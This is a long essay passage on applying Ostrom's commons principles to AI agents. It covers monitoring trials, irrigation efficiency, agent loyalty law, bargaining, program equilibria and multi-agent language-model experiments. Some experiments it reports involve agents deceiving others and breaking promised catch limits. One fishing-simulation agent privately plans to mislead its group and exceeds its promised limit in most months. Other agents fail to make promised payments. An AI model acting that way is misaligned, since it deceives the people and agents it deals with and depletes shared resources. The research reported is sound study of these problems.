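The largest field experiment on Ostrom's principles tested monitoring through coordinated trials in six countries. Slough, Rubenson and colleagues report the results in *Adoption of community monitoring improves common pool resource management across contexts*. They randomly chose 400 communities to receive a monitoring programme and compared them with 347 others. The resources were groundwater in Brazil and Costa Rica, surface water in China, and forests in Liberia, Peru and Uganda. None was an irrigation canal, but the random choice avoids the selection problem in Nepal.

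Local people were trained and paid to check the resource and report to their neighbours for at least a year. On average, communities with monitors used less of the resource or polluted it less, and people there were better informed and more satisfied. The effects were modest, and Purohit's policy brief with the same title adds that they were largest where overuse was most severe.

The researchers also asked people whether they disapproved of damaging the resource and would help to protect it. Monitored communities scored higher on this measure than the others in Liberia and lower in Peru, with no consistent change overall. Use of the resource therefore fell even though people did not generally become more public-spirited. This is encouraging for software agents, which may respond to monitoring even if they have no concern for the forest.

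In five of the countries, at least 80% of the communities kept up the monitoring in every quarter. The exception was Brazil, where, according to *Understanding uptake of community groundwater monitoring in rural Brazil*, few of the 80 communities took it up despite careful preparation, and they were less likely to do so where leaders or residents found it hard to coordinate. The water-level sensors were unusable in some places, and the organisations running the programme had fewer people working locally. Groundwater is also much harder to watch than a canal, because nobody can see a neighbour's pump lowering the water table.

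### When handing over control fails

The success of farmer-run canals encouraged governments to transfer agency-run ones to associations of water users. Regmi writes that officials in Nepal often saw these associations as a way to secure farmers' cooperation and did little to help them govern. The farmers had little confidence in the transfer and didn't want to put time into it. Norman Uphoff said that agencies in the Philippines and elsewhere often struggled to get or keep good results even after copying the structures and incentives of farmer-run systems.

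An improvement project can also destroy an organisation that already works. The Chiregad project in Nepal built permanent headworks and lined canals in an area where five villages each had their own irrigation system. The Department of Irrigation appointed a new committee that included none of the villages' existing water managers. All five villages had enough water before the project, but only three received it consistently afterwards.

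Even where users have a vote, a few powerful families or officials can control the decisions. Cox and colleagues found that this was the main complaint about the principle that users should help make the rules. The critics objected to committees that offered participation only on paper, not to participation itself. Ostrom counted something as a rule only if most of the people it affects know about it and expect others to watch for violations and punish them, so a new association with a printed constitution may have no working rules.

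Outside opportunities can weaken cooperation too, because a farmer who can earn a living elsewhere has less to lose if the canal fails. In a study of 48 irrigation communities in south India, Pranab Bardhan found more cooperation in those with a guard and less in those with closer ties to towns and markets.

### When efficient irrigation uses more water

Better irrigation equipment often does not leave more water for others. Crops take up part of the water that reaches a field, and the rest drains into a river or seeps into the ground, where somebody else may use it. Farmers and engineers count this return flow as a loss, although much of it is lost only to the farm.

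Suppose a farm takes 100 units of water from a river. With traditional flooding, the crops consume 50, and the other 50 return to the river for farms downstream. The farmer then installs drip pipes, which get 90% of the water to the crops. If the farmer waters the same field as before, the farm takes only about 56 units, but the crops still consume 50, so the river below the farm has no more water than before. If the farmer keeps taking 100 units and uses the water saved to plant more land, the crops consume 90, and the return flow drops from 50 to 10, leaving downstream users with 40 fewer units.

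*Confronting the paradox of irrigation efficiency*, a summary in Atlas of Science by three researchers who study the problem, reports that subsidies for drip irrigation in the Indian state of Rajasthan increased the amount of water that farmers applied and consumed. It also reports that more efficient farming along Idaho's Snake River and in two Moroccan basins reduced the amount of water seeping back into the aquifers below.

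*The paradox of irrigation efficiency* (Grafton, Williams and colleagues, 2018) concludes that greater efficiency rarely makes more water available to the public. It recommends measuring where water goes across a whole river basin and capping how much farmers can extract. The cap has to allow for return flows. In the example, a cap of 100 units per farm would not stop the loss downstream, because the farm never takes more than 100. Limits on fishing days fail similarly when boats become better at catching fish.

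Agents could have a similar effect on clinic appointments. Some clinics may already give late cancellations to people who walk in. A patient who wanted one of those slots might see it as wasted, and an agent that spotted it within seconds would book it. The clinic would then treat no more patients than before, and people without agents would lose slots they used to get, much as farmers can lose the return flow from their neighbors' fields.

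### What the principles need from people

Low fines worked in the Spanish huertas partly because a farmer also had to face the neighbours. An agent that maximizes only its user's money would treat the fine as a price. Suppose an extra hour of water is worth €50 and the fine for stealing it is €100. The agent will steal whenever the chance of getting caught is less than one half. If inspectors catch one theft in sixteen, the fine has to exceed €800 to deter it. If a meter at every gate records every withdrawal, a fine above €50 is enough.

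Reliable detection can therefore provide much of the deterrence that shame provides among people. Shame can still help, as long as users have to answer for what their agents do. A Valencian farmer called before the court would be just as embarrassed if software had opened the gate. Penalties that start small and rise with each offence also require a record of past offences, and an agent that can come back under a new name will only ever pay the fine for a first one.

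The boundary rule carries over well to software if each allowance belongs to a verified person. Agents could also easily calculate shares, including the Taos arrangement that guarantees a minimum in a dry year. But such rules depend on knowing what people need. Farmers in Taos can check this by looking at each other's fields, while an agent reporting its user's needs has a reason to exaggerate them.

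Software makes it easy to log requests, but the results in the table suggest that it matters who controls the records. A company that earns more when people use more doesn't answer to the users who lose out, however complete its logs are. The users would need to be able to read the records, challenge them and replace whoever keeps them.

It is less clear how much of the benefit of talking carries over to AI agents. The agents that shared a simulated lake also overused it less when they could talk, so face-to-face contact isn't essential. But much of their gain may have come from working out a safe catch together, whereas the laboratory players kept promises even when breaking them would have earned them more. An agent will keep such a promise only if its design or its user's interests give it a reason to.

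People don't have to hand over every decision to their agents at once. Ostrom separates the rules that govern daily use from the rules for changing them. An agent could swap tonight's watering turn with a neighbour's agent while its user still votes on how turns work. Agents could also help write the rules, but then users might no longer know the rules well enough to notice when others break them. Whether people or agents do the daily work, small groups can fit inside larger ones and governments can respect users' right to organise. On a commercial platform, the owner would have to respect that right too.

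Mutual vulnerability is the hardest thing to reproduce because it came from the work the canal needed, not from a rule. A shared system could give slower users some leverage by making faster users depend on them. For example, it could withhold next week's allowance from users at the head of the queue until those at the back confirm that they received this week's share, and use its own records to settle any dispute.

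## Agents loyal to the user alone

There is a serious case for building agents that answer only to their users, even though such agents may seem bad for shared resources, which have so often been depleted. People who deal with large companies need somebody on their side, and agents that represent their users faithfully might reach agreements that the users would never find time to negotiate.

### What loyalty requires

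The common law of agency covers relationships such as those between client and lawyer or company and director. It requires an agent to act for the principal's benefit in everything connected with the relationship. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) applies this law to AI. A loyal agent may not profit from the principal's transactions, help the other side in a deal, work for a competitor, or use the principal's confidential information for anyone else's purposes.

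Kolt doubts that AI agents are loyal to the user alone by default, since companies build the most advanced ones for profit. Google's assistant draws on 29 of the company's own products, according to Colville, who warns that a dominant provider could charge merchants commissions and favour advertisers. Such a conflict of interest could cause overuse by itself. For example, a provider that earned a commission on every restaurant booking would gain if its agent booked more tables than the user wanted. Stricter loyalty to the user would then help the restaurant too.

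Confidentiality matters because an agent needs a lot of information about its user to bargain well. If a farmer tells her agent that she would pay up to €80 for an hour of water, and the agent's provider shares this with the agent of the neighbour selling it, the price will probably be just under €80.

The law also supports the idea that loyalty means more than obeying the latest instruction. Kolt cites the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an authoritative summary of American law, under which an agent must interpret the principal's wishes reasonably and sometimes ask about them. But if a farmer knows that the canal may run dry in August and still wants the water tonight, a loyal agent can't overrule her just because it prefers a different outcome.

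### Who speaks for society

Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, call an agent loyal only to its user an advocate. It would run on the user's own hardware or in an encrypted private cloud and have no obligations to a platform. They contrast representatives, who act for one side, with go-betweens, who deal with both sides and can shape the transaction to benefit themselves. They say today's platforms shape transactions in this way.

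They also warn that the techniques developers use to align an agent can make it enforce a company's rules, whether or not those rules are legitimate. Somebody has to define what society wants before an agent can serve it, and that will often be the developer or a government with power over the developer. Suppose a water company gives every farmer an agent that puts the valley's interests first. If the company decides that the valley benefits most when its largest customer gets the water, the other farmers' agents will work against them, and they may never find out. If each agent were loyal to its own farmer, the dispute would at least be in the open.

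In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier describes user loyalty as the innermost of several layers. The law limits what any agent may do, the provider's terms limit it further, and within those limits the agent advocates for its user. Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, expects competition to drive out disloyal agents. That depends on users being able to switch agents easily, and Colville doubts they could if a few companies dominate.

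The comparison with lawyers has a weakness: a lawyer can serve one client wholeheartedly because the other side has a lawyer too and a judge decides between them, whereas a fishing agent that empties a lake faces no opponent or judge. Kapoor and colleagues concede that agent advocates don't address collective action problems, but see no reason why they must make those problems worse. Loyal agents will protect a shared resource only if they can also make agreements with one another.

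### Paying a neighbour to hold back

The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that people can settle many such conflicts by bargaining. Suppose an hour of water is worth €50 to a farmer upstream and €80 to a neighbour downstream. If the farmer has the right to the water, the neighbour can pay €65 for it and both gain €15. If the neighbour has the right, the farmer won't offer enough to buy it. The neighbour gets the water either way, but pays for it only if the farmer has the right.

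If arranging the deal took €40 worth of time, though, that would exceed the €30 gain and nobody would bother. *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) predicts that AI agents will cut such costs dramatically, because they can search, negotiate and transact for their users. Obadia (2026) bases a research programme at ARIA, a British government research agency, on the same expectation. Krier imagines a delivery truck's agent seeing a higher price for a street where a child has asthma, then paying the residents or taking another route.

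Coase's result, as usually stated, requires well-defined property rights as well as cheap bargaining (Lü 2025, *The Coase Theorem and Ideal Exchanges*). Under open access, paying one boat to stay in port just leaves more fish for the next boat. *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) describes a similar result for software that learns by trial and error. Without property rights, two agents may be unable to reach the best joint outcome, but suitable payments can restore it once the rights exist.

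Agents can trade rights but can't decide who should have them. Krier says that decision is a collective choice, which should start from existing law and change through democratic politics. The choice affects who uses the resource as well as who gets paid, because a poor farmer may sell water cheaply to get cash now, even if the water would have been worth more to the farm later.

Some of the effort that agents would save people is useful. A reader commenting on Krier's essay points out that effort can show how much somebody wants something. A price can show this too, but it reflects what people can afford as well as what they need.

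### What happens when self-interested agents can make deals

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agreements work among agents told to maximise only their own points. Six language models played four games for two or three players, including the prisoner's dilemma. In one version, agents could propose contracts with payments that depended on what each player did, then vote on which to use. In another, they could let a mediator with public rules decide for them. For example, a mediator can cooperate for everyone if all the players use it, but defect for those who use it if anyone does not.

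| Arrangement | Share of the possible gain from cooperation | Share after users switch to the models that earn most |
|---|---|---|
| No agreement possible | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, with changing partners | 23% to 32% | not calculated |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

The last column comes from a simulation in which models that earn more gradually replace those that earn less. It is the best evidence for the loyal design, since the agents cooperated out of self-interest and competition between them strengthened cooperation. However, the contracts and mediators always worked as intended, and no game had more than three players.

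Promises help much less without enforcement. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents cross a board of coloured tiles, each needing chips that the other held. An agent could promise to pay for its partner's later moves. On average, agents failed to make 32% of these payments, either because they refused or had run out of chips. The figure ranged from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for a small Qwen model.

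When the agents could first negotiate a contract that software then carried out, their average joint score rose from 77% to 89% of the maximum. Contracts written in ordinary language, with another model judging which moves they covered, could make results worse. On boards where each player needed the other, both finished 79% of the time with software-run contracts, 61% with no contract and 46% with ordinary-language contracts. Both kinds of contract usually covered too few tiles, but agents with an ordinary-language contract more often assumed it was enough and stopped trading.

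On boards where only one player needed help, coded contracts raised the weaker player's score by 68% and made no significant difference to the stronger player's. A farmer at the head of a canal might likewise see little reason to sign a contract with farmers downstream. The weaker side could in principle pay for the help, but these agents rarely found deals that benefited both.

### A promise that depends on everyone else's

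Users may not need to pay one another if each agent can hold back on the condition that the others do too. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) shows how computer programs can do this by reading one another's code before they act. In one example, two programmers decide whether to let others use their disk space.

The five users from the repeated game get 50 each if all hold back and about 28 each if none do, while a lone cheat gets 90. Suppose each user now submits a program to a computer they all trust. Every program contains the same rule, which is to take the agreed share if all five programs are identical and otherwise to take as much as in the overuse equilibrium.

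If all five users submit this program, every program holds back and each user gets 50. A user who submits a greedier program gets at most 28, rather than 90, because the other four programs detect the difference and stop holding back. Everyone submitting the shared program is therefore a Nash equilibrium. Unlike the threat of retaliation next season, the rule works even among users who will never meet again.

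Tennenholtz proved that programs of this type can sustain, in equilibrium, any outcome that gives each player at least the lowest payoff the others could force on that player. These outcomes include very unequal divisions, so users still have to agree on the shares. It is also still an equilibrium for every program to always overuse the resource.

The exact-match rule is also fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that an irrelevant comment in one copy of the code is enough to end cooperation. With five users, one missed software update would leave each of them 22 worse off.

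A more robust program bases its choice on what the other programs will do rather than on how their code is written. One version cooperates with a small probability, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its choice. The small probability prevents two such programs from simulating each other forever. Oesterheld (2022) showed in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* that this program also cooperates with one that cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so two users' agents wouldn't need the same software to cooperate.

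Programs that simulate each other are harder to design for larger groups. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) explains that with three players, each simulation may start two more, so the number of simulations can keep growing unless the programmers find a way to limit it. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) found that language models can write programs that analyse an opponent's code and adapt to it, but those games had only two players.

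Verification is a bigger obstacle outside the laboratory. A farmer could submit a cooperative program and then open the gate by hand. Two copies of the same language model can also act differently if their users have given them different instructions, and publishing those instructions would break confidentiality. It would be better to put the commitment in a small public program that controls the gate and keep the rest of the agent private, though somebody would still have to make sure that no water goes around the gate.

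### Assistants as mediators

A mediator can help even when nobody needs to give anything up. *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare* (Madmon and Tennenholtz, 2026) gives an example in which two users' agents need to use the same message format but prefer different ones. If the agents match, one user gets 5 and the other gets 3. If they don't, both users lose 2. In the equilibrium where each agent chooses at random, the users' expected total is less than 2 out of a possible 8. A mediator that tosses a coin and tells both agents which format to use gives each user an average of 4, and neither user gains if their agent ignores it. A mediator could likewise stagger the charging of electric cars.

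Such advice is not enough to protect a fish stock, because an agent can gain by ignoring advice to catch less. To protect the stock, the mediator must control the catch, as in *CoopEval*, or have some other way to make the agreement binding.

Madmon and Tennenholtz argue that mediation should start earlier, when users choose which agents to send. In another invented example, two users each pick the agent that is individually best, and both end up with 3.90. They would have got 3.91 and 4.23 with stronger models and no tool for looking up market prices. If a platform banned the tool, their total would rise from 7.80 to 8.47, but the user who had wanted the tool would get slightly less than before.

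If one company's assistant represented every farmer on a canal, the company could mediate easily because it would already have all their requests. But it would also be the kind of go-between that Kapoor and colleagues warn about. To keep each agent loyal to its user, the mediator has to be a separate service that the agent can refuse on the user's behalf.

### Holdouts and large groups

People who are free to refuse a bargain can enjoy its result without contributing. In *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, Dixit and Olson (1997) point out that people first decide whether to take part, and only those who do then bargain.

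The one-period game from earlier shows roughly how much this matters. Suppose the users who join an agreement do what is best for them as a group and share the benefit equally, while anyone outside does what is individually best. With ten users and a best total of 250, each gets 25 if they all join and about 8 if there is no agreement. If one stays out, that user gets 111 and the other nine get about 12 each. The nine still have reason to go ahead, because 12 is more than they would get without an agreement, but each user would prefer to be the one who stays out. If a second user also stays out, the remaining eight do slightly worse than with no agreement, and the agreement collapses.

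Even with one holdout, the ten users keep 89% of the best possible total, compared with 33% if they never agree. With a hundred users, the agreement is still worthwhile for the rest if up to eight stay out. With eight outside, the group keeps 36%, compared with 4% without an agreement. Voluntary agreements are therefore well worth having in this model, but they work less well in large groups, and those who refuse to join gain the most.

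These figures leave out the cost of bargaining. In Dixit and Olson's model of public goods, full efficiency is possible, but even very small bargaining costs rule it out. People may do better than the theory suggests, however. When Hong and Lim (2016) tested a version of the model in the laboratory, staying out did less damage than predicted, particularly in larger groups.

Conditional programs could solve the problem if nine users refused to hold back until the tenth joined. The tenth would then get 25 by joining or 8 by staying out. But if the tenth stayed out anyway, the nine would each lose about 4 by continuing to refuse, so they would be tempted to rewrite their programs. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) argues similarly that when many firms are deciding whether to automate, the main obstacle to cooperation is that each still gains by defecting, even if negotiation costs nothing.

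Krier suggests that members of a group privately enter the lowest payment they would accept, and that software combine these into one take-it-or-leave-it offer. He argues that exaggerating is then pointless, because it puts the deal at risk without raising one's own share. That holds only for members whose number doesn't affect the price. If ten boat owners each get the highest minimum that anyone entered, an owner who would accept €60 can raise everyone's payment to €90 by entering €90, as long as the buyer will still pay. Krier's other remedy is a recurring fee in proportion to the price each person claims, which would make exaggeration expensive. But somebody would need the power to collect the fee from people who never agreed to it.

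Large groups also have trouble finding deals that suit everyone. In an experiment by Imas and Krishnan, each AI agent started with one good and needed another. Barter worked with very few agents, but with 8 to 12, fewer than half of the trades succeeded. The agents could issue IOUs but never used them as money. When the researchers set up an exchange with money, every agent got the good it needed. Farmers' agents would probably do better with a market for watering turns than with hundreds of private negotiations.

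### People who are not at the table

Coase's result covers only the people who take part in the bargain. Five fishers whose licences expire next year could quickly agree to empty the lake and share the proceeds, leaving no fish for whoever came next. Permanent rights that they could sell, such as catch shares, would help, but future users would still count only as far as today's owners expect them to pay.

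People without agents may also be left out, and leaving out even one person can be enough to break an agreement that requires everyone to join. Krier proposes publicly funded agents or computing credits, much as governments pay for public defenders. More people would then have an agent to represent them, but it might not represent them well.

Kulveit (2025), in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerment*, objects that companies and governments will have better agents than individuals do. Today a person who sues a large company can sometimes outwit it, because the company also relies on human brains. A person relying on a cheap model is unlikely to outwit a company using the best model it can afford. A company can also design its agents to share information and act together, while individuals' agents serve people who want different things.

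*CoopEval* offers some support for the worry about weaker models. On a scale where 1 is what a player gets if everyone cooperates, GPT-4o averaged 0.45 in the games with contracts, while Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14, even though both could propose and vote on the contracts.

Krier replies that agents also make it easier for individuals to act as a group. If a factory wants to increase its emissions, the agents of 10,000 residents could form a coalition almost at once and name a single price. Whether this works depends on who holds the right to decide on the emissions. If the factory needs every resident's consent, nobody can benefit from the deal while staying out of it. But if the residents have to pay the factory to stop, each has a reason to let the others pay.

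Kulveit accepts that personal representatives would help somewhat, and that people would be worse off if only companies and states had them. But he thinks individuals also need something like a state that is committed to empowering its citizens. That seems right for a fishery shared by a trawler company and a hundred small boats. The small boats' agents could help them organise but couldn't make the company accept a limit.

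### What the agent should tell its user

Suppose a farmer asks for an extra hour of water every night in June and July, which would earn her €400. If all twenty farms on the canal did the same, the reservoir would be dry by mid-August and each farm would lose crops worth €3,000.

Under the law that Kolt describes, an agent must make a reasonable effort to pass on facts that are material to its duties or that the principal would want to know. Here the agent should tell her what she would gain from the extra water, how much taking it would harm her neighbours, and what she would lose if their agents did the same. It should say how sure it is of these estimates and whether any rule forbids the extra hour. If an agreement is possible, it should offer to propose one, for instance that each farm takes no extra water as long as the meters show that the others haven't either. Then it should ask what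 she wants to do.

The agent should include the harm to the neighbours in its warning because many people would want to know about it, even if some wouldn't care. But it must not exaggerate the danger or quietly take less than she asked for, because either would serve someone else's goal while pretending to serve hers.

Asking her every night would defeat the purpose of having an agent, so she could set a standing rule and hear from the agent again only if the reservoir fell below an agreed level. A warning may also improve the agent's decisions, since models in the experiments could often describe the consequences of overuse but overused the resource anyway.

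If she still wants the water after hearing all this, and the law allows it, an agent loyal only to her will open the gate.

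## Agents whose objective includes the collective

An agent that took the other nineteen farms into account might open the gate for half an hour, or leave it shut. Developers can build in this restraint by giving other people's benefits some weight in the agent's objective, by capping what the agent takes, or by having it act only as it would want every similar agent to act.

### Weights, limits and universal rules

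In the one-period game, a loyal agent ignores the loss its effort causes to other users. Suppose it instead counts a benefit to any of them as worth w times the same benefit to its own user. A weight of 0 makes it purely loyal, and a weight of 1 makes it count everyone equally. The agent now stops adding effort when A − bX = bx + wb(X − x), where the last term is the weighted loss to the others. If all N agents do this, total effort is

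NA/(b(N + 1 + w(N − 1))).

The table gives the share of the best total benefit that the group keeps.

| Weight on others | 5 users | 10 users | 100 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56% | 33% | 4% |
| 0.1 | 68% | 54% | 35% |
| 0.5 | 94% | 92% | 89% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Agents can avoid most of the damage without being selfless. Even a small weight on other people's interests helps a lot in a large group, because each agent's effort affects so many people. But the agent has to estimate what others gain and what they will do. In X's computing experiment, public-spirited agents with a weight of 1 did worse than selfish ones because some of them requested enough capacity for everybody.

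A fixed limit avoids these estimates. In GovSim's lake, a limit of 10 tons per agent keeps the stock full, but it stops working when conditions change. If a sixth agent arrives and also takes 10 tons, the lake is empty in the third month. The same happens if disease kills a fifth of the fish and five agents keep taking 10 tons each. A limit of one-tenth of the current stock would work after the disease but not with the extra agent, so somebody has to keep the limit up to date.

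Universalization means asking what would happen if everyone in the same position did the same thing. In the one-period game, an agent following this rule chooses x to maximise x(A − bNx), which gives A/(2bN), its share of the planner's total. The agent needs to know how many users there are, but it doesn't have to weigh anyone else's welfare.

Piatti and colleagues tested this idea in GovSim by telling agents that the stock would shrink if everyone fished more than a stated amount. The groups sustained the resource significantly longer. Silverio et al. later found that the stated number produced most of the improvement, so the test is better evidence that limits help than that moral reasoning does.

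The universalization rule can also mislead. If sixteen agents share a large server and a small one, it is bad for all of them to choose the large one and worse for all to choose the small one. They would have to universalize something like "choose the large server three times out of four". When users differ, the result depends on how the agent describes the situation. "Everyone takes an equal share" and "everyone takes a share in proportion to their land" are both universal rules, and an agent serving a large farm would find the second more convincing.

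### What developers publish

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company writes that models need judgment for situations their instructions don't cover, "while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight". Two of the Spec's five values concern third parties. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm includes taking account of foreseeable consequences, and care includes "attending to the circumstances of those affected".

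An empty reservoir is a foreseeable consequence of twenty farms taking extra water, but the user may still make the final decision. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, notes that the revision now lets users explicitly override the principle on controlling side effects. He regrets the change but also reports an AI model's view that it makes no practical difference. He quotes a passage in which OpenAI warns against a model that privately decides "what future society should choose". An agent that followed this guidance would probably warn the farmer and then do much as she asked.

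Under the constitution Anthropic published in January 2026, Claude should care about the people its actions affect as well as those it is helping. Because Claude usually can't verify who is asking, it should also imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choose the response that works best as a policy for all of them. This is close to universalization, and it suits a model whose many copies will tend to answer alike. The method is most obviously useful for requests that are innocent from most people and dangerous from a few. Overuse is different because each request may be harmless by itself, like Gemini's calls to two dealerships for Woodward.

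### The user who switches

Restraint is hard to maintain when users can choose another agent. Suppose five agents each keep to a fifth of the optimal total effort, so that each user gets 0.05, in units of A²/b. If one user switches to a loyal agent, the new agent triples that user's effort. That user then gets 0.09, while the other four get 0.03 each. The table shows what happens as more users switch.

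| Users with loyal agents | Each loyal agent's user gets | Each restrained agent's user gets | Share of the best total kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.050 | 100% |
| 1 | 0.090 | 0.030 | 84% |
| 2 | 0.054 | 0.023 | 72% |
| 3 | 0.040 | 0.020 | 64% |
| 4 | 0.032 | 0.018 | 59% |
| 5 | 0.028 | – | 56% |

Each user gains by switching to the loyal agent, however many others have already switched, but once all five have done so, they get little more than half of what they started with. A company selling the loyal agent could truthfully advertise that its customers get more than their neighbours. After one user switches, those who keep to the limit still do slightly better than they would under general overuse, but after a second switches they no longer do, much as with holdouts from a bargain.

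Agents with a welfare weight are even easier to exploit than agents with a fixed limit. When a rival takes more, further effort does more harm, so they take less. If four agents have a weight of 0.5, a user who switches to a loyal agent gets about 0.13, and the others get less than 0.03 each. With a weight of 1, the four stop completely, and the loyal agent's user gets the entire maximum total benefit of 0.25. A developer who wants to protect fair shares therefore has to add a limit, or an objective that accounts for how the benefit is shared.

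### Copying whoever earns most

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, simulated this kind of switching in larger populations. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write strategies under either collective instructions, with words such as "altruistic" or "prosocial", or selfish ones, with words such as "opportunistic" or "self-interested". Each model then turned its strategies into programs, which could play in groups of up to 256 without further calls to the model.

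In the resource game, each player takes either a restrained share or twice as much in each of 20 rounds. If everyone is restrained, they remove half the stock and it grows back completely. If everyone takes double, nothing is left after the first round. Claude's and GPT's collective programs did well at every group size when all the players used them. Gemini's did well in groups of four, but in groups of 64 their poor strategy meant they reached only half of the possible range of welfare, despite their collective objective.

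Willis and colleagues then gave each of 512 simulated users a model and an instruction. After a set of games, each user compared earnings with a randomly chosen user and sometimes copied that user's choices. Earnings had only a mild influence on copying, which was 50% likely when both users had earned the same and 73% likely at the largest possible gap. The table shows the population after 2,000 rounds of copying, with welfare scaled from the worst possible result (0%) to the best (100%).

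| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |
| Public good | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Disaster that half the group must pay to prevent | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |

Small groups do better partly because some of them happen to contain only collective users, who then earn a lot and attract imitators. If half the population is collective, this happens on average in one of every sixteen groups of four, but practically never in a group of 64. Restraint should therefore survive more easily among a few farms on a branch canal than among thousands of people using a booking site.

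In the disaster game, collective programs also wasted money by contributing too often. Only half the players had to contribute, so a user who switched to a selfish program could often save the money without causing the disaster.

The simulation leaves out reasons people might not switch, including the effort involved, brand loyalty and concern for others. The players were also anonymous and couldn't communicate. Willis and colleagues present the results as a sign of where competition pushes users, not as a forecast.

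### One boat among five

In the fishing experiment by Kumar and colleagues, the fish lasted a full year in all five runs with groups of five ordinary agents. When the researchers replaced one of the five with an agent trained on descriptions of exploitative AI users, the fish lasted 3.7 months on average. The replacement caught about 23 tons in the first month, while the others caught 10 tons each. It privately planned to mislead the others in every run, and after promising a limit, it exceeded that limit in 82% of the months.

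In one run, the agent took 30 tons in the first month and then planned to take 12 in each of the next two, reasoning that the others would accept such a small excess as a mistake. But if one agent takes even 12 tons a month from the start and the other four keep taking 10, the lake is empty in the fifth month.

This agent is a poor stand-in for a loyal one. Its training concerned users who exploit people, and it also did badly by its own standard. If it kept to its plans in that run, it caught 69 tons before the lake collapsed, little more than half of the 120 tons it could have caught by keeping to the limit all year. When overuse destroys a stock, a user gains less by switching agents than the one-period game suggests, as long as the new agent looks ahead.

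Training agents for goodwill had mixed results. With one agent per group trained on descriptions of helpful users, 14 of 15 groups lasted the year. With five such agents, only 6 of 15 did, fewer than with ordinary agents. The extra training may have damaged other skills, since Kumar and colleagues had to fix some of the problems the retrained models had with the simulation's response formats.

In *You Only Align Once*, Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that a single aligned agent could spread cooperation to untrained agents through conversation alone, in a team version of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. This may work only on agents with no settled strategy. In Kumar's fishery, the ordinary agents complained about the overfishing, and the other agent made promises it didn't keep.

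### Shared defaults and conditional restraint

If every major provider built in the same restraint, most users would have no less restrained product to switch to. Providers would have to do this deliberately. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* reports that recent models consistently defect in one-shot dilemmas, but that prosocial prompts or training can help "when model providers and users choose to deploy it". Willis and colleagues suggest testing whether such defaults would change the outcome of their simulation, but they haven't done so.

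A default could be useful even if some agents didn't follow it. In the example with fixed limits, the group keeps 84% of the best total when one user in five has a loyal agent. But each provider could win customers by abandoning the default, and people can run openly available models under any instructions. Restraint that depends on a prompt is also easy to remove. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, a single sentence of framing raised the rate at which agents accepted their own removal from a fishing group from 2.5% to 91%. Developers can train restraint more deeply into a model, but users would then find it harder to see what they lose by it.

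Agents can protect themselves by holding back only while others do. If the four restrained agents in the example abandon their limits as soon as they notice the loyal agent, the user who switched will soon get 0.028 instead of 0.09. Switching then benefits that user only until the others respond, as in the repeated game.

Deciding how much cheating to tolerate is difficult. In the public-goods game, Claude's and GPT's collective programs tended to cooperate as long as a fair minority did, and group welfare collapsed when about 40% of the programs were collective. Gemini's came closer to requiring that everyone else had cooperated. Such a strict condition gives a cheat little to exploit, but one agent's mistake can end cooperation for the whole group. The players also saw only how many others had cooperated, so they couldn't respond to the specific agent that hadn't. On a metered canal, the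 farms could withhold cooperation from one neighbour, for example by refusing to swap turns, and keep cooperating with the rest.

### When a contract can't cover everything

Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* that an agent's motives matter even when agreements are enforceable, because no contract can distinguish every relevant situation. Suppose a lake can support a catch of 50 tons in a good year and 30 in a bad one, but the official survey arrives too late for the limit to reflect the difference. A limit of 30 wastes fish in good years. With a limit of 50, selfish crews will overfish in bad years, but crews that care about the group will stop at 30 if they can see that fish are scarce.

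Huang and colleagues prove that in such cases every available contract leaves selfish agents short of the best outcome, while agents that give enough weight to the group's welfare can reach it. The shortfall follows almost immediately from their assumption that in some situations no available contract makes the best outcome an equilibrium for selfish agents. The result's practical importance depends on how often that assumption holds. They acknowledge that it fails when a contract can cover every relevant difference or attach large enough payments to the right outcome.

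They also tested five models in two-player games where contracts could cover whether an agent cooperated but not how hard it worked. The table gives average scores for reaching the best joint outcome in their version of the prisoner's dilemma.

| Instruction to the agents | No contract | Unenforced contract | Enforced contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise your own payoff | 0% | 10% | 39% |
| Neither instruction | 9% | 89% | 87% |
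| Maximise the group's payoff | 99.5% | 100% | 99.9% |

When there was no hidden effort, the gap between selfish and prosocial agents under an enforced contract was only 16 percentage points and could have been due to chance. Models given neither instruction (the middle row) did nearly as well as prosocial ones once they had discussed a contract, even an unenforced one. The results are therefore as much evidence against telling agents to be selfish as for giving them an explicit weight on the collective.

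In a version of the GovSim fishing simulation, prosocial groups caught about 120 tons more in total than selfish groups and lasted about four months longer. Unenforced agreements added only about 30 tons, and enforced agreements added nothing because the agents set limits far below what the lake could support and rarely revised them. The prosocial agents were told to maximise the group's catch, which is nearly what the researchers measured, so the gain partly reflects agents following their instructions.

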